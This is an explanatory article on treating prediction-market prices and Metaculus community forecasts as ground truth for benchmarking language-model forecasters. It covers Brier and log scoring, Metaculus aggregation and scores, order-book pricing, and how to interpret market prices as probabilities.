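# Prediction markets and community forecasts as ground truth for evaluating forecasting systems

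## What does it mean to use a crowd forecast as ground truth?

Prediction markets and forecasting platforms publish probabilities for future events, such as an election result, a ceasefire or next month's inflation figure. A market's probability comes from the price at which people trade a contract on the event, while a forecasting platform pools its users' estimates. Researchers who build automatic forecasting systems, now mostly from large language models, take test questions from both kinds of site, compare their systems with the published probabilities, and sometimes score a system by how close it comes to those probabilities. "Ground truth", the machine-learning term for the correct answers in a test, has come to cover all three uses.

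It is not obvious whether to judge a forecast against the outcome or against the event's probability. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) illustrates the difference with a die. The best possible forecast for rolling a six is 1/6, but the recorded outcome will be 1 or 0. Nobody can observe the probability of a real event, and the 2028 presidential election, unlike a die roll, can't be repeated to estimate it.

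Evidence from single outcomes accumulates slowly. *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) simulates a series of elections with an oracle who knows that the favourite's true chance of winning each one is 89%. The oracle needed seven elections, or 28 years, to have more than a 95% chance of showing a better record than a pundit who guesses by coin toss. Against a rival with 85% accuracy, the oracle needed 2,588 years.

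Evaluators want many questions, and prediction markets and forecasting platforms have them. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a regularly updated test for language models, could initially draw on 2,060 questions from four such sites.

### The platforms

The physicists Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright launched Metaculus in 2015. Anyone can sign up and enter a probability. In *Less Noise, More Truth*, an account of its method, Metaculus stresses that it does not run a prediction market, because its forecasters stake no money and compete for places on leaderboards, and for medals and cash prizes in tournaments. Outsiders usually quote the community prediction, a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight.

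Shayne Coplan founded Polymarket in New York in 2020. Its traders deposit cryptocurrency and buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of 60%. After a settlement with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (the federal derivatives regulator), Polymarket blocked customers in the United States from 2022 until December 2025.

Kalshi also runs a real-money exchange for the same kind of contract, under a licence from that commission. Tarek Mansour and Luana Lopes Lara founded the company in 2018 and opened the exchange in July 2021. Most of the money on both sites is bet on topics that few evaluators care about. A former chief technology officer of Metaculus, writing in Asterisk (2026), put sport at roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume, and sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections together at over 80% of Polymarket's.

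Manifold is a play-money market where users write the questions. The Iowa Electronic Markets, which the University of Iowa runs for research and teaching, take real-money stakes of $5 to $500. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, competed in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, held in the early 2010s. The project called the participants with the best records "superforecasters", and a successor company still recruits people under that name. Studies often hire superforecasters as the human standard. They are a different group from Metaculus's Pro forecasters, whom Metaculus employs.

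### Scoring a probability

The usual score is the Brier score, which goes back to *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, worried that forecasters were learning to game the scoring scheme instead of studying the weather, and he looked for a scheme that gave them no reason to do so. In its present form, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The main alternative is the log score, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, for which higher scores are better.

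| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Log score if it happens | Log score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

The two differ mostly at the extremes. No forecast can cost more than 1 on the Brier score, whereas a forecast of 0% for something that then happens has a log score of minus infinity. (Levy, who used a log-type score to train models, cut it off at −5 for this reason.)

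Both scores are strictly proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines this to mean that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting what she believes. Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. Suppose the score were the probability given to what happened. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance and reports p would expect a score of 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which is 0.3 + 0.4p. This is largest at p = 1, so she would maximize her expected score by claiming certainty.

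For the Brier score the proof takes a few lines, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, set it out. Let the true probability be q and the report p. With probability q the event happens and the penalty is (1 − p)²; with probability 1 − q it doesn't and the penalty is p². The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is the forecaster's own error, which is zero only when p = q. If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, while forecasts of 90% and 50% both have a worse expected score of 0.25.

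The second term, q(1 − q), does not depend on the forecast. A perfect forecaster of coin tosses always scores 0.25. On events with a true chance of 5%, a perfect forecaster averages 0.0475, and a bad one who says 20% every time, four times too high, still averages 0.07. Judged by these scores alone, the bad forecaster looks more than three times as good as the perfect forecaster of coin tosses. A reader can therefore learn almost nothing from a Brier score of 0.10 on its own, since it might be excellent on close elections and poor on long shots. Gneiting and Raftery's rule is that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. The *Asterisk* analysis, for example, covered thousands of markets on Kalshi and Polymarket but could hardly compare their accuracy with that of Metaculus or Manifold, because too few questions overlapped.

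People often mistake calibration for accuracy. A forecaster is calibrated if, for each probability she gives, events happen that often, so that those she puts at 70% happen 70% of the time. Calibration is a property of a series of forecasts, and a forecaster can achieve it without telling one day from another. Where it rains on three days in ten, forecasting 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. In Brier's worked example, ten real forecasts, covering a spell with three rainy occasions, scored 0.19, better than the 0.42 that a constant 30% would have scored. (His original score counted rain and no-rain separately and so ran from 0 to 2. The modern scale halves these figures, giving the constant forecast 0.21, which is 0.3 × 0.7.) Forecasts can also separate wet days from dry ones quite well and still be poorly calibrated. In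 a longer series of 85 forecasts that Brier tabulated, rain followed only about half of those between 80% and 100%.

### Outcome source, yardstick, stand-in

Suppose Polymarket prices a question at 70% and a system forecasts 90%. An evaluator can use the Polymarket price in three ways, each of which requires different assumptions.

One option is to ignore the 70% and use the platform only for its questions and their resolutions, the platform's official rulings on how the questions came out. The system scores 0.01 if the ruling is yes and 0.81 if it is no. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes a test of this kind that takes 30 questions a day from Polymarket events due to resolve the next day, so that results arrive within two or three days. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) uses Kalshi contracts on whether a given word will appear verbatim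 in the transcript of a company's earnings call, and takes Kalshi's ruling as the outcome.

This use requires questions to be resolved correctly, but it doesn't require the crowd to forecast well. One wrong resolution can raise the squared error of a sound 95% forecast from 0.0025 to 0.90. The system also must not know the answer when it forecasts, and the questions must be worth asking. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) cites a Manifold question, "Will I lift weights today?", and the *Asterisk* author kept only 6,797 of about 194,000 Kalshi and Polymarket markets as potentially useful to anyone besides the people betting.

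A thousand questions amount to roughly a thousand tests only if the forecasts' errors are independent, and errors in forecasts of the same election tend to be correlated. By a formula from Grimmer and colleagues, 50 state-level calls whose errors correlate at 0.2 measure a forecaster's accuracy about as precisely as four or five independent calls would. Fifty markets on the course of one war presumably have the same problem.

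The evaluator can also use the 70% as a reference forecast, scored on the same resolution as the system's forecast. If the event happens, the market scores 0.09 and the system 0.01, so the system's edge over the market is 0.08. If it doesn't, the market scores 0.49 and the system 0.81, so the edge is −0.32. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's benchmark works this way, using the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell at the forecast deadline as the market price.

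The advantage shows in the algebra. Write b for the market price, subtract the system's expected Brier score from the market's, and q(1 − q) cancels:

expected edge = (b − q)² − (p − q)².

Subtracting the system's score from the market's removes the unavoidable part of the score and leaves the market's error minus the system's. This is the best available solution to the problem of unequal difficulty, but it is incomplete because how much a system can beat the market by still depends on how wrong the market was.

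A crowd forecast used as a yardstick must meet every requirement for an outcome source, because the resolution still decides the score. The price doesn't have to be correct, but the comparison must cover the same questions at the same moment and include some account of what each side knew. The crowd must also be worth beating. Beating a price set by only a few people shows little skill, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* found that in each month of the second half of 2024, more than half of the Manifold questions that resolved had attracted fewer than 12 forecasters.

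*Prediction Arena* (2026) has models trade real money at live market prices. Profit is a rougher measure of forecasting skill than a score, because it also depends on the size and timing of the bets. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov report that over 57 days of trading, six leading models each lost between 16% and 30.8% on Kalshi, while losses on Polymarket averaged 1.1%. The same models are unlikely to have been that much worse at forecasting on one site than on the other.

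Both of these uses require waiting for the event. An evaluator who doesn't want to wait can use the 70% price in place of the outcome and score the system by its squared distance from that price, (0.90 − 0.70)² = 0.04. This test treats the crowd's forecast as the truth, so it needs the strong assumption that the price equals the probability, or at least misses it by much less than the systems being compared differ from one another.

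When the market price is wrong, scoring against it can reverse the ranking of forecasters. Suppose the market price is 70%, a system forecasts 90%, and the true probability is 90%. Scored on outcomes, the system has an expected Brier score of 0.09, which is better than the 0.13 expected for a rival that copies the market, since lower is better. Scored against the current price, the rival gets 0 and the system gets 0.04. Under this rule, no forecaster can score better than a copy of the market, and a more accurate forecaster is penalized for differing from it.

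Levy openly uses crowd forecasts as a stand-in for true probabilities because outcomes are a noisy training signal. A model that correctly forecasts 1/6 will sometimes earn a lower reward than a wild guess. To measure the effect of this noise, Levy trained a small model on school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. The model got about 75% right when trained on the true answers, but only about 65% when trained on the result of a coin flip weighted by each answer. That was slightly worse than a model rewarded only for correct formatting, which got about 67.5%. Levy then trained models on current prices from the 512 Polymarket markets with the highest volume. One with 1.5 billion parameters ended with an average log-type score of −0.415, compared with −0.62 for Anthropic's much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

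That result measures agreement with Polymarket. Levy's small model had been trained to match Polymarket prices and Claude had not, and the comparison used no outcomes, so it can't show which of them forecasts events better. The case against learning from outcomes has also weakened. In an October 2026 note, Levy regretted a step in the reward formula that had since been shown to harm calibration when results depend on chance, and accepted that this undercuts the outcome-based experiments.

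An evaluator can also score a forecast against a later market price instead of the current one. This requires a weaker assumption, because the market may have moved towards the system's view by then. In the 2024 design of ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues scored forecasts on unresolved market questions by their squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast, reasoning that crowd forecasts tend towards the truth as resolution approaches. Once a question resolved, they replaced that score with one based on the outcome. A leaderboard average could therefore include both kinds of score, in proportions that changed as questions resolved.

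## How is the Metaculus community forecast made?

Metaculus calculates its community forecast from the probabilities that users enter, whereas a market price comes from trading. For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus uses only each user's most recent forecast. It numbers these forecasts from oldest to newest, starting at 1, and gives forecast number n a weight proportional to e^√n. The community prediction is the weighted median, which is the value at which the weights, added up from the lowest forecast, first reach half their total.

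Suppose five people have forecast on a question that stays open for a year.

| Forecaster | Age of forecast | Forecast | n | e^√n | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 days | 30% | 1 | 2.72 | 9% |
| Ben | 21 days | 45% | 2 | 4.11 | 14% |
| Chloe | 9 days | 35% | 3 | 5.65 | 19% |
| Dev | 2 days | 60% | 4 | 7.39 | 25% |
| Eva | today | 65% | 5 | 9.36 | 32% |

The three lowest forecasts (Ana's, Chloe's and Ben's) together have 43% of the weight. Adding Dev's brings the total to 68%, which is past the halfway point, so the community prediction is Dev's forecast of 60%. Without the recency weights, it would be 45%.

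Metaculus uses a median because it responds to big changes of opinion but not much to outliers. If Eva had entered 99% instead of 65%, the community prediction would still have been 60%, while a weighted average would have risen from 52% to 63%.

The weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their age. Metaculus lets users "reaffirm" an old forecast, which counts as making it again. If Ana reaffirms her 30%, her forecast goes from the smallest weight to the largest, and the community prediction drops from 60% to 45% even though nobody has changed their mind. The prediction is steadier when more people have forecast, because roughly √N of N forecasters need to update to move it substantially. With 100 forecasters, the newest 12 forecasts have about as much total weight as the other 88.

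By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast once a tenth of the question's lifetime has passed without the user updating or reaffirming it, though users can change this setting. On a ten-year question, the default lets a forecast stand for a year. Withdrawals can change the community prediction. In Metaculus' example, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, which gives a community prediction of 60%. When the person at 60% withdraws, the prediction falls to 50%, the midpoint of the two remaining forecasts.

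Order of arrival is a crude guide to which forecasts are out of date, because how quickly a forecast becomes outdated depends on what has happened since it was made. In *Kairosis*, Hassoun, Powell and MacKay (2024) instead use the forecasts themselves to estimate when opinion last shifted. For each moment while a question is open, they calculate the probability that the forecasts before and after it come from different distributions. They add up these probabilities over time and use the running total to weight a median, so that forecasts made since the probable last shift count most. They report that this method outperforms the standard ones.

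Bots do not count towards the community prediction by default. Metaculus labels aggregates that do include them "Include Bots" in the sidebar. The community prediction is one of the baselines for AI models in FutureEval, Metaculus' running comparison of them, which *AI forecasting in 2026* describes. If bots counted, the models would partly be competing against themselves. The rule can't exclude a person who asks a chatbot and types in its answer. In downloaded data, the community prediction is called "recency_weighted", a name Metaculus adopted when it revised its programming interface.

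### Numeric and multiple-choice questions

On numeric and date questions, users submit a whole probability distribution, which they shape with sliders. Metaculus combines these by taking a weighted average of the distributions. If half the weight is on forecasts near 10 and half on forecasts near 20, the combined distribution has a hump at each and very little at 15. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) writes the same kind of combination as

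f(x) = Σ πₘ fₘ(x),

where fₘ is the distribution from forecaster m and πₘ is that forecaster's weight. The study gathered 1,275 forecasts from 442 people on Metaculus. Most of them submitted distributions whose median was below the true value, and reweighting a crowd does little about an error that most of its members share.

People who quote a numeric forecast usually give only the median of the combined distribution. *Metaculus and medians*, a post criticizing this habit, calculated the average implied by the community's distribution, up to its 99th percentile, for a question about the number of infections. The average was about 4.7 million, nearly 19 times the quoted figure. Nearly two-thirds of it came from the top 5% of the distribution, which the author suspected forecasters had drawn without much thought. Evaluators who need the tail of a Metaculus distribution may therefore be relying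 on the part that forecasters considered least.

The probabilities in a multiple-choice forecast must add up to 100%, but the medians for the individual options may not. If three equally weighted forecasters give three options 50/30/20, 30/50/20 and 20/20/60, the medians are 30%, 30% and 20%. These total 80%, and rescaling turns them into 37.5%, 37.5% and 25%. Metaculus also has question groups, which put several separate questions on one page. It doesn't rescale these forecasts, even when only one of the outcomes can happen. Anyone who reads a question group as a single distribution has to do the rescaling themselves.

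### The retired Metaculus Prediction

Metaculus used to publish a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which adjusted each user's forecasts for calibration and gave more weight to users with better records. Users usually couldn't see this aggregate while a question was open. Some research reports its performance as the performance of "Metaculus". *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023), for example, used it as the crowd's forecast of exchange rates.

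The Metaculus Prediction was only slightly more accurate than the community prediction. On questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score was 0.107, against 0.108 for the community prediction. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* gives 0.122 against 0.127 over all questions, with larger differences in some categories, including AI. Metaculus deprecated the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024 and now shows it only as a historical record.

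### Baseline, peer and spot scores

Until late 2023, Metaculus ranked users by a points system that mixed two things: how much better a forecast was than chance, and how much better it was than other people's. It then split these into the baseline score and the peer score, both built on the log score. Write P for the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the baseline score for a yes-or-no question as

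baseline score = 100 × (ln P − ln 0.5) / ln 2 = 100 × (log₂ P + 1).

A forecast of 50% scores 0, and certainty in the right answer would score 100. If the forecast is 80% and the event happens, log₂ 0.8 is −0.32 and the score is 100 × (1 − 0.32) = +68. If the event doesn't happen, the forecast gave the actual outcome a probability of 20%, so log₂ 0.2 is −2.32 and the score is 100 × (1 − 2.32) = −132. Like the log score, this score is strictly proper. For example, someone who believes the probability is 80% expects about +28 from reporting 80% and +21 from reporting 90%. Metaculus accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the worst possible score is −897.

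For questions with N options, the formula uses 1/N instead of 0.5 and ln N instead of ln 2. For numeric questions, it uses the height of the forecast distribution at the true value instead of P, and the divisor is 2, which Metaculus chose so that average scores would roughly match those on yes-or-no questions.

The peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else on the same question:

peer score = 100 × (ln P − average of ln Pᵢ over the other forecasters).

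On any one question, the peer scores of all participants add up to zero, but the community prediction's peer score is usually positive, even though it sits in the middle of the crowd. This is partly because the log score penalizes large misses heavily, and the median usually avoids them. Suppose a fourth person joins the earlier three forecasters, who gave 80%, 60% and 20%, and copies the community prediction of 60%. If the event happens, the copy earns a peer score of +27, because the person at 20% drags down the average of the others. If it doesn't happen, the copy earns 0. The community prediction also updates more often than most individuals do.

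A copy of the median can still score below zero on a single question. With forecasts of 10%, 20% and 90%, it scores −27 if the event happens and +65 if it doesn't. But over many questions the community prediction averages well above zero, so a system with a positive average peer score has beaten the average forecaster but may still be worse than the community prediction. To show that the system is better, its developer has to compare its score with the community prediction's on the same questions.

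Metaculus averages both scores over the whole time a question is open. Suppose a question runs for five days and resolves yes. A user skips the first day, then forecasts 40% on the second, 70% on the third and fourth, and 80% on the fifth. The user's daily baseline scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, which average to a final score of +27. If a question resolves early, the remaining days count as zeros.

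Without the zeros, users could gain by being dishonest, although the zeros look unfair to people who were right. Metaculus gives the example of someone with a 20% chance of losing their job this week and, if they keep it, a 5% chance of losing it at the end of the year. The honest forecast is 24% this week and 5% afterwards. Without the zeros, its expected baseline score is +36, while a forecast of 99% this week and 5% afterwards has an expected score of +68, because an early "yes" ends the question while the 99% still stands. With the zeros, the expected scores are +56 for the honest forecast and +48 for the false one.

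Time-averaging makes it harder to evaluate AI systems, which often forecast a question only once. In the five-day example, a system that made a single forecast, also 80%, on the last day would score +14, because the four earlier days count as zeros. The user scored +27, but the difference is weak evidence about skill. Metaculus also calculates spot scores, which use the same formulas but count only the forecast standing at one moment. By default, that is when Metaculus reveals the community prediction.

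### Why Metaculus hides the crowd forecast at first

Copying the community forecast is a good strategy for a forecaster who wants to put in little effort. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) reports the opinion of one of its authors, then among the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus, that someone who entered the community median every time "with no thought" could reach the top 100 within a few months. The advantage is easiest to calculate for a plain average under the Brier score, where lower is better. Whichever way the question resolves, the average forecast scores lower than the forecasters' mean score by exactly the variance of their forecasts. For forecasts of 80%, 60% and 20%, the difference is 0.062.

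The old points system had a related problem, since even quick guesses on many questions could earn points. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* contrasted this with PredictIt, a real-money market, where someone who bet on a thousand random numbers would lose a lot of money. Metaculus co-founder Aguirre defended the system, arguing that more forecasts make the site more useful.

Metaculus now hides the community prediction for a period after a question opens, partly to keep the first few forecasts from swaying later forecasters. The length of this period varies between questions. In tournaments, hiding the prediction also makes copying less profitable. Metaculus points out that a simple bot has nothing to copy during this time and will score poorly if it just enters 50%, so good forecasters can build a lead.

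When Metaculus launched the new scores, a reader asked whether forecasters could collect endless baseline points by copying the community prediction. Metaculus agreed that copying would earn a high score, and said that hidden periods, during which forecasters can't see the community prediction, "mitigate this issue somewhat".

For an evaluator, the community prediction at the moment it is revealed has one advantage over later ones: nobody has yet been able to copy it. But it draws on fewer people, and they have seen less news. Later community predictions contain an unknown share of copied forecasts. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* adds that people who copy the crowd to pick up easy points seldom come back to update, which makes the crowd forecast slower to react to news.

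Charles Dillon looked for signs of such herding in *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality*, an analysis of Metaculus questions that predates the new scores. If later forecasters mostly copied the median, the range containing the middle half of forecasts should narrow as more people joined, but its average width was 22 percentage points with four forecasters and 21 with 32. The median also kept moving, by 7 points on average between the 16th and the 32nd forecaster. This is decent evidence that copying doesn't become more common as the crowd grows, but it doesn't rule out a constant share of copiers. A commenter on the analysis found that users pick the exact median more often than expected, even after accounting for their preference for multiples of five.

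### How many forecasters are enough?

The community prediction is the middle forecast among the people who chose to answer a question. Most of them are unpaid, and the number who answer varies a lot from question to question. Dillon found a median of 75 forecasters for yes-or-no questions from 2019 and 2020, and 38 for numeric ones.

Dillon tested whether the number of forecasters matters by scoring the community prediction on 626 resolved yes-or-no questions, each of which had lasted less than a year, a quarter of the way through the question's lifetime. Each doubling of the number of forecasters was associated with a Brier score 0.012 lower. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.026 lower to 0.002 higher, so it narrowly includes no effect. Popular questions might also be easier, which could explain some of the association.

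Dillon therefore also followed individual questions as their crowds grew. Among 163 questions that had drawn between 32 and 90 forecasters, the average Brier score was 0.236 when two people had forecast, 0.197 at eight and 0.179 at 32. Some of that improvement must come from news that arrived in the meantime. Dillon concluded that accuracy improves slowly after about ten forecasters, and that a community prediction based on ten deserves nearly as much confidence as one based on 30. The commenter held the news roughly constant by sampling forecasts from just before questions closed, and saw improvement up to about 100 forecasters.

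Based on these figures, dropping Metaculus questions with fewer than ten forecasters removes the noisiest community forecasts from a benchmark. A much higher cut-off would discard many usable questions and improve the quality of the crowd only modestly.

On questions with at least 100 forecasters, the median forecast of the 5 to 30 users with the best records has on average done worse than the median of all forecasters. This result comes from choosing users from a leaderboard after the fact, so it doesn't show that hiring good forecasters is pointless. Metaculus picks its Pros partly for the quality of their written reasoning and requires at least 75 resolved questions and a year of experience. Pros also work on assigned questions, whereas a top user on the leaderboard may have entered a forecast months ago and forgotten it.

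Stale forecasts should reduce accuracy most on questions where news arrives often. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found that the crowd was less accurate on questions where its forecast had moved more, with a correlation of 0.26 between total movement and the Brier score. Slow updating would produce this pattern, but eventful questions are also harder to forecast, which would produce it too.

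The median also doesn't account for how confident forecasters are. In a prediction market, a trader who has spent a week studying a question can stake more money on it. On Metaculus, that person's forecast has the same weight as a guess entered at the same time, and if it is already above the median, raising it further doesn't change the median, as with Eva's 99%. A reader raised this when the new scores came out. Metaculus staff replied that they were considering letting users exclude a forecast from their peer score, and that the Good Judgment Project had tried asking forecasters for their confidence but stopped because it didn't work.

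## When does a market price stand for a probability?

Traders can show how confident they are by how much they stake, but a market price also depends on which offers are open, how traders turn their beliefs into bets, and what it costs to trade and to wait for the payout. A median of forecasts avoids these complications.

### How a trade works

Polymarket and Kalshi match buyers with sellers through an order book, a list of offers that nobody has yet accepted. A bid is an offer to buy at a given price, and an ask is an offer to sell. The spread is the gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask. Depth is the number of shares that traders are offering to buy or sell at each price.

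Traders, not the exchanges, set the price. Polymarket's *Prices & Orderbook* explains how a new market gets its first price. If one trader bids 60 cents for a Yes share and another bids 40 cents for a No share, the exchange converts their combined dollar into one Yes share and one No share. When the question resolves, the winning share pays $1 and the other pays nothing.

Anyone who holds one share of each kind can also exchange the pair for $1 before the question resolves. This helps keep the sum of the two prices close to $1. If Yes cost 60 cents and No cost 35, traders could buy both for 95 cents and collect a dollar.

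Kalshi's contracts work much the same way. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) explains that the Yes buyer deposits the price, the No buyer deposits the rest of the dollar, and the exchange holds both deposits until settlement. A bid of 26 cents for No is therefore an offer to sell Yes at 74 cents. For this reason, Kalshi's data feed lists only bids, and programmers can find the lowest Yes ask by subtracting the highest No bid from $1, according to Kalshi's *Getting Orderbook Data*.

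Makers are traders who post an offer and wait, and takers are traders who accept one. According to Kalshi figures that Bartlett and O'Hara quote, big institutions account for only about 5% of matched bids. The rest come from more than 2,000 smaller makers, some of them individuals.

### Last trade, midpoint and the price after a $1,000 order

"The market price" can mean the price of the last trade or the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask. The table compares these two prices in two order books, before and after someone spends $1,000 on Yes shares. The deep book's bid and ask come from an example on Kalshi's help pages; the other starting figures are invented.

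| | Thin book | Deep book |
|---|---|---|
| Best bid | 52 cents (300 shares) | 71 cents (75,000 shares) |
| Best ask | 60 cents (400 shares) | 74 cents (5,010 shares) |
| Last trade | 68 cents | 71 cents |
| Midpoint | 56 cents | 72.5 cents |
| Average price paid for $1,000 of Yes | 67.3 cents | 74 cents |
| Last trade after the order | 75 cents | 74 cents |
| Midpoint after the order | 63.5 cents | 72.5 cents |

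In the thin book, the buyer takes all 400 shares at 60 cents for $240. Suppose the next asks are 600 shares at 66 cents and 1,000 at 75 cents. The buyer takes the 600 for $396 and spends the remaining $364 on about 485 shares at 75 cents. In the deep book, $1,000 buys only 1,351 of the 5,010 shares on offer at 74 cents, so the midpoint doesn't move. The last trade price still rises by three cents, because the latest trader was a buyer and the one before was a seller.

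Polymarket's website displays the midpoint unless the spread is wider than 10 cents, in which case it displays the last trade. The thin market would therefore show 56% before the $1,000 order. The order would leave a spread of 52 to 75 cents, so the site would then show the last trade, 75%, which is 19 points higher.

The choice of price can also change the result of a comparison. Suppose a system forecasts 62% in the thin market before the order arrives, and the event happens. The system's Brier score is 0.144, compared with 0.194 for the midpoint and 0.102 for the last trade, so the system beats the midpoint but loses to the last trade. Anyone publishing a benchmark therefore has to state which price they recorded and when. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use the midpoint, whereas Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) use last traded prices in *Makers or Takers*, their study of Kalshi. The midpoint is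 usually the better choice because it reflects offers that are still open, while the last trade may be days old. When the spread is very wide, neither price is very informative.

Evaluators can't always recover the right price later. According to Polymarket's *Prices and Order Books*, the company keeps prices at three-hour and twelve-hour intervals permanently but guarantees one-minute data for only seven days. Kalshi publishes past bids and asks, but Bartlett and O'Hara found usable quotes for only about 7% of the trades in their sample, because Kalshi doesn't keep hourly quotes for most short-lived markets. Evaluators who want the midpoint at the time of a forecast should save it then.

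Software can also record a price that no trader offered. If a Polymarket outcome has never traded and its order book is empty, a request for its last trade price returns 0.5 as a placeholder. A benchmark that stored this number would treat it as a 50% market forecast, which is easy to beat on most questions.

Total depth is a poor guide to how hard a price is to move. An example order book in Polymarket's documentation has a midpoint of 8.5 cents and bids for more than two million shares at 1 cent, which would only matter if the price fell that far. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) measured how depth on Polymarket is distributed over the ten best price levels on each side. In the median market, the best level held 13.6% of that depth, slightly more than the 10% an even distribution would give. The orders that set the midpoint are therefore usually a small part of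 the nearby money, and an order too large for the best level continues into the next one.

Markets on unlikely events have some of the weakest order books. Dubach, who ran that study, found much wider quoted spreads on low-probability outcomes. *A Portfolio Underwriting AMM for Tail Liquidity in Rare-Event Prediction Markets* (2026) recorded the books of 673 Polymarket long shots on 24 September 2026, all priced between 0.5 and 5 cents with at least two weeks to run. In the 159 markets with $100,000 or more in waiting orders, 10,000 shares (only about $200 worth at a midpoint of 2 cents) typically cost 1.12 times the midpoint. The paper proposes an automated market maker, a program that quotes prices itself. Outside the most liquid quarter of markets, the program would have filled a 10,000-share order more cheaply than the existing book, or been the only way to fill it, in 64% of markets.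 For 100,000 shares, the same was true in all of them.

Manifold uses an automated market maker, so a market always has a price, even if its author is the only person who has traded. In a simple version, a pool starts with 100 Yes and 100 No shares and a price of 50%, and the formula keeps the product of the two numbers constant. A bet of 50 on Yes then moves the price to 69%, but the same bet in a pool ten times larger would move it to only 52%. Because users bet play money, they have less reason to correct a bad price and lose less by setting one.

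### From traders' beliefs to a price

Even a firm price in a deep order book may not equal the traders' average opinion. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2005) gave the first formal analysis of this problem. It assumes that traders disagree about the probability, care only about expected profit and are each too small to affect the price. In the simplest case, they also have equal budgets.

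At a price of p, everyone who thinks the event is more likely than p spends her whole budget on Yes, and everyone who thinks it less likely spends everything on No. A dollar buys 1/p Yes shares or 1/(1 − p) No shares. Shares come in pairs, so the two totals must match. If F is the fraction of traders who buy Yes, then

F/p = (1 − F)/(1 − p), which gives F = p.

At 60 cents, then, 60% of traders think the chance is above 60% and the other 40% think it is below. The price doesn't reveal how far above or below. The mean belief is lowest if the 60% are only just above the price and the 40% think the event impossible, which gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. It is highest if the 60% are certain that the event will happen and the 40% are only just below the price, which gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. In general,

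p² ≤ mean belief ≤ 2p − p².

The price is at the midpoint of the range of possible mean beliefs, but that range is wide unless the price is near $0 or $1. At 50 cents it runs from 25% to 75%, and at 95 cents from 90% to nearly 100%. A price of 60 cents, for example, could come from a market where 60% of traders put the probability at 65% and the rest at 55%, for a mean of 61%, or from one where 60% put it at 95% and the rest at 50%, for a mean of 77%. Manski reports that these findings hold even if traders revise their beliefs in plausible ways after seeing the price.

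The economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied with a different model of how people bet. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, set out conditions under which the price equals the mean belief. The main case is log utility, where traders maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth. Such a trader avoids staking everything, because losing it all would be infinitely bad. With wealth w and belief b, the number of Yes shares she buys is

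w(b − p) / (p(1 − p)),

where a negative number means that she buys No. A small disagreement with the price leads to a small bet. Across all traders, purchases of Yes and No must cancel out, so the sum of w(b − p) is zero. The price is then the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth.

Suppose one trader has $1,000 and thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening, while another has $2,000 and thinks the chance is 50%. If both have log utility, the price is (1,000 × 0.8 + 2,000 × 0.5)/3,000, or 60 cents. The first buys 833 Yes shares for $500, and the second buys 833 No shares for $333. If both instead care only about expected profit, as in Manski's model, the price is 50 cents. The first trader spends all $1,000 on 2,000 Yes shares, and the second, who thinks 50 cents is a fair price, is willing to take the other side.

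Pooling forecasts by wealth gives traders who are right more influence on later prices, because they gain money. But it also lets a rich trader with a bad forecast outweigh many poorer traders with good ones.

Which model fits better depends on how risk-averse traders are and how much their beliefs vary. Wolfers and Zitzewitz find that prices are usually close to the mean belief across a broad class of models. The choice of model hardly matters when beliefs are close together, because both models put the price between the lowest and highest belief. If beliefs are far apart, the better model depends on whether traders bet more the more they disagree with the price.

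Professionals seem unlikely to stake everything on a one-point disagreement, as Manski's traders do. Someone who deposits $50 for fun, or who runs into a limit such as the $500 cap on the Iowa Electronic Markets, is more likely to trade that way. The wealth-weighted mean of traders' beliefs is therefore a reasonable default interpretation of the price in a busy market with professional traders. If a market has a few small accounts and strong disagreement, the mean belief could fall anywhere in Manski's wide range. The price alone doesn't show which kind of market it is.

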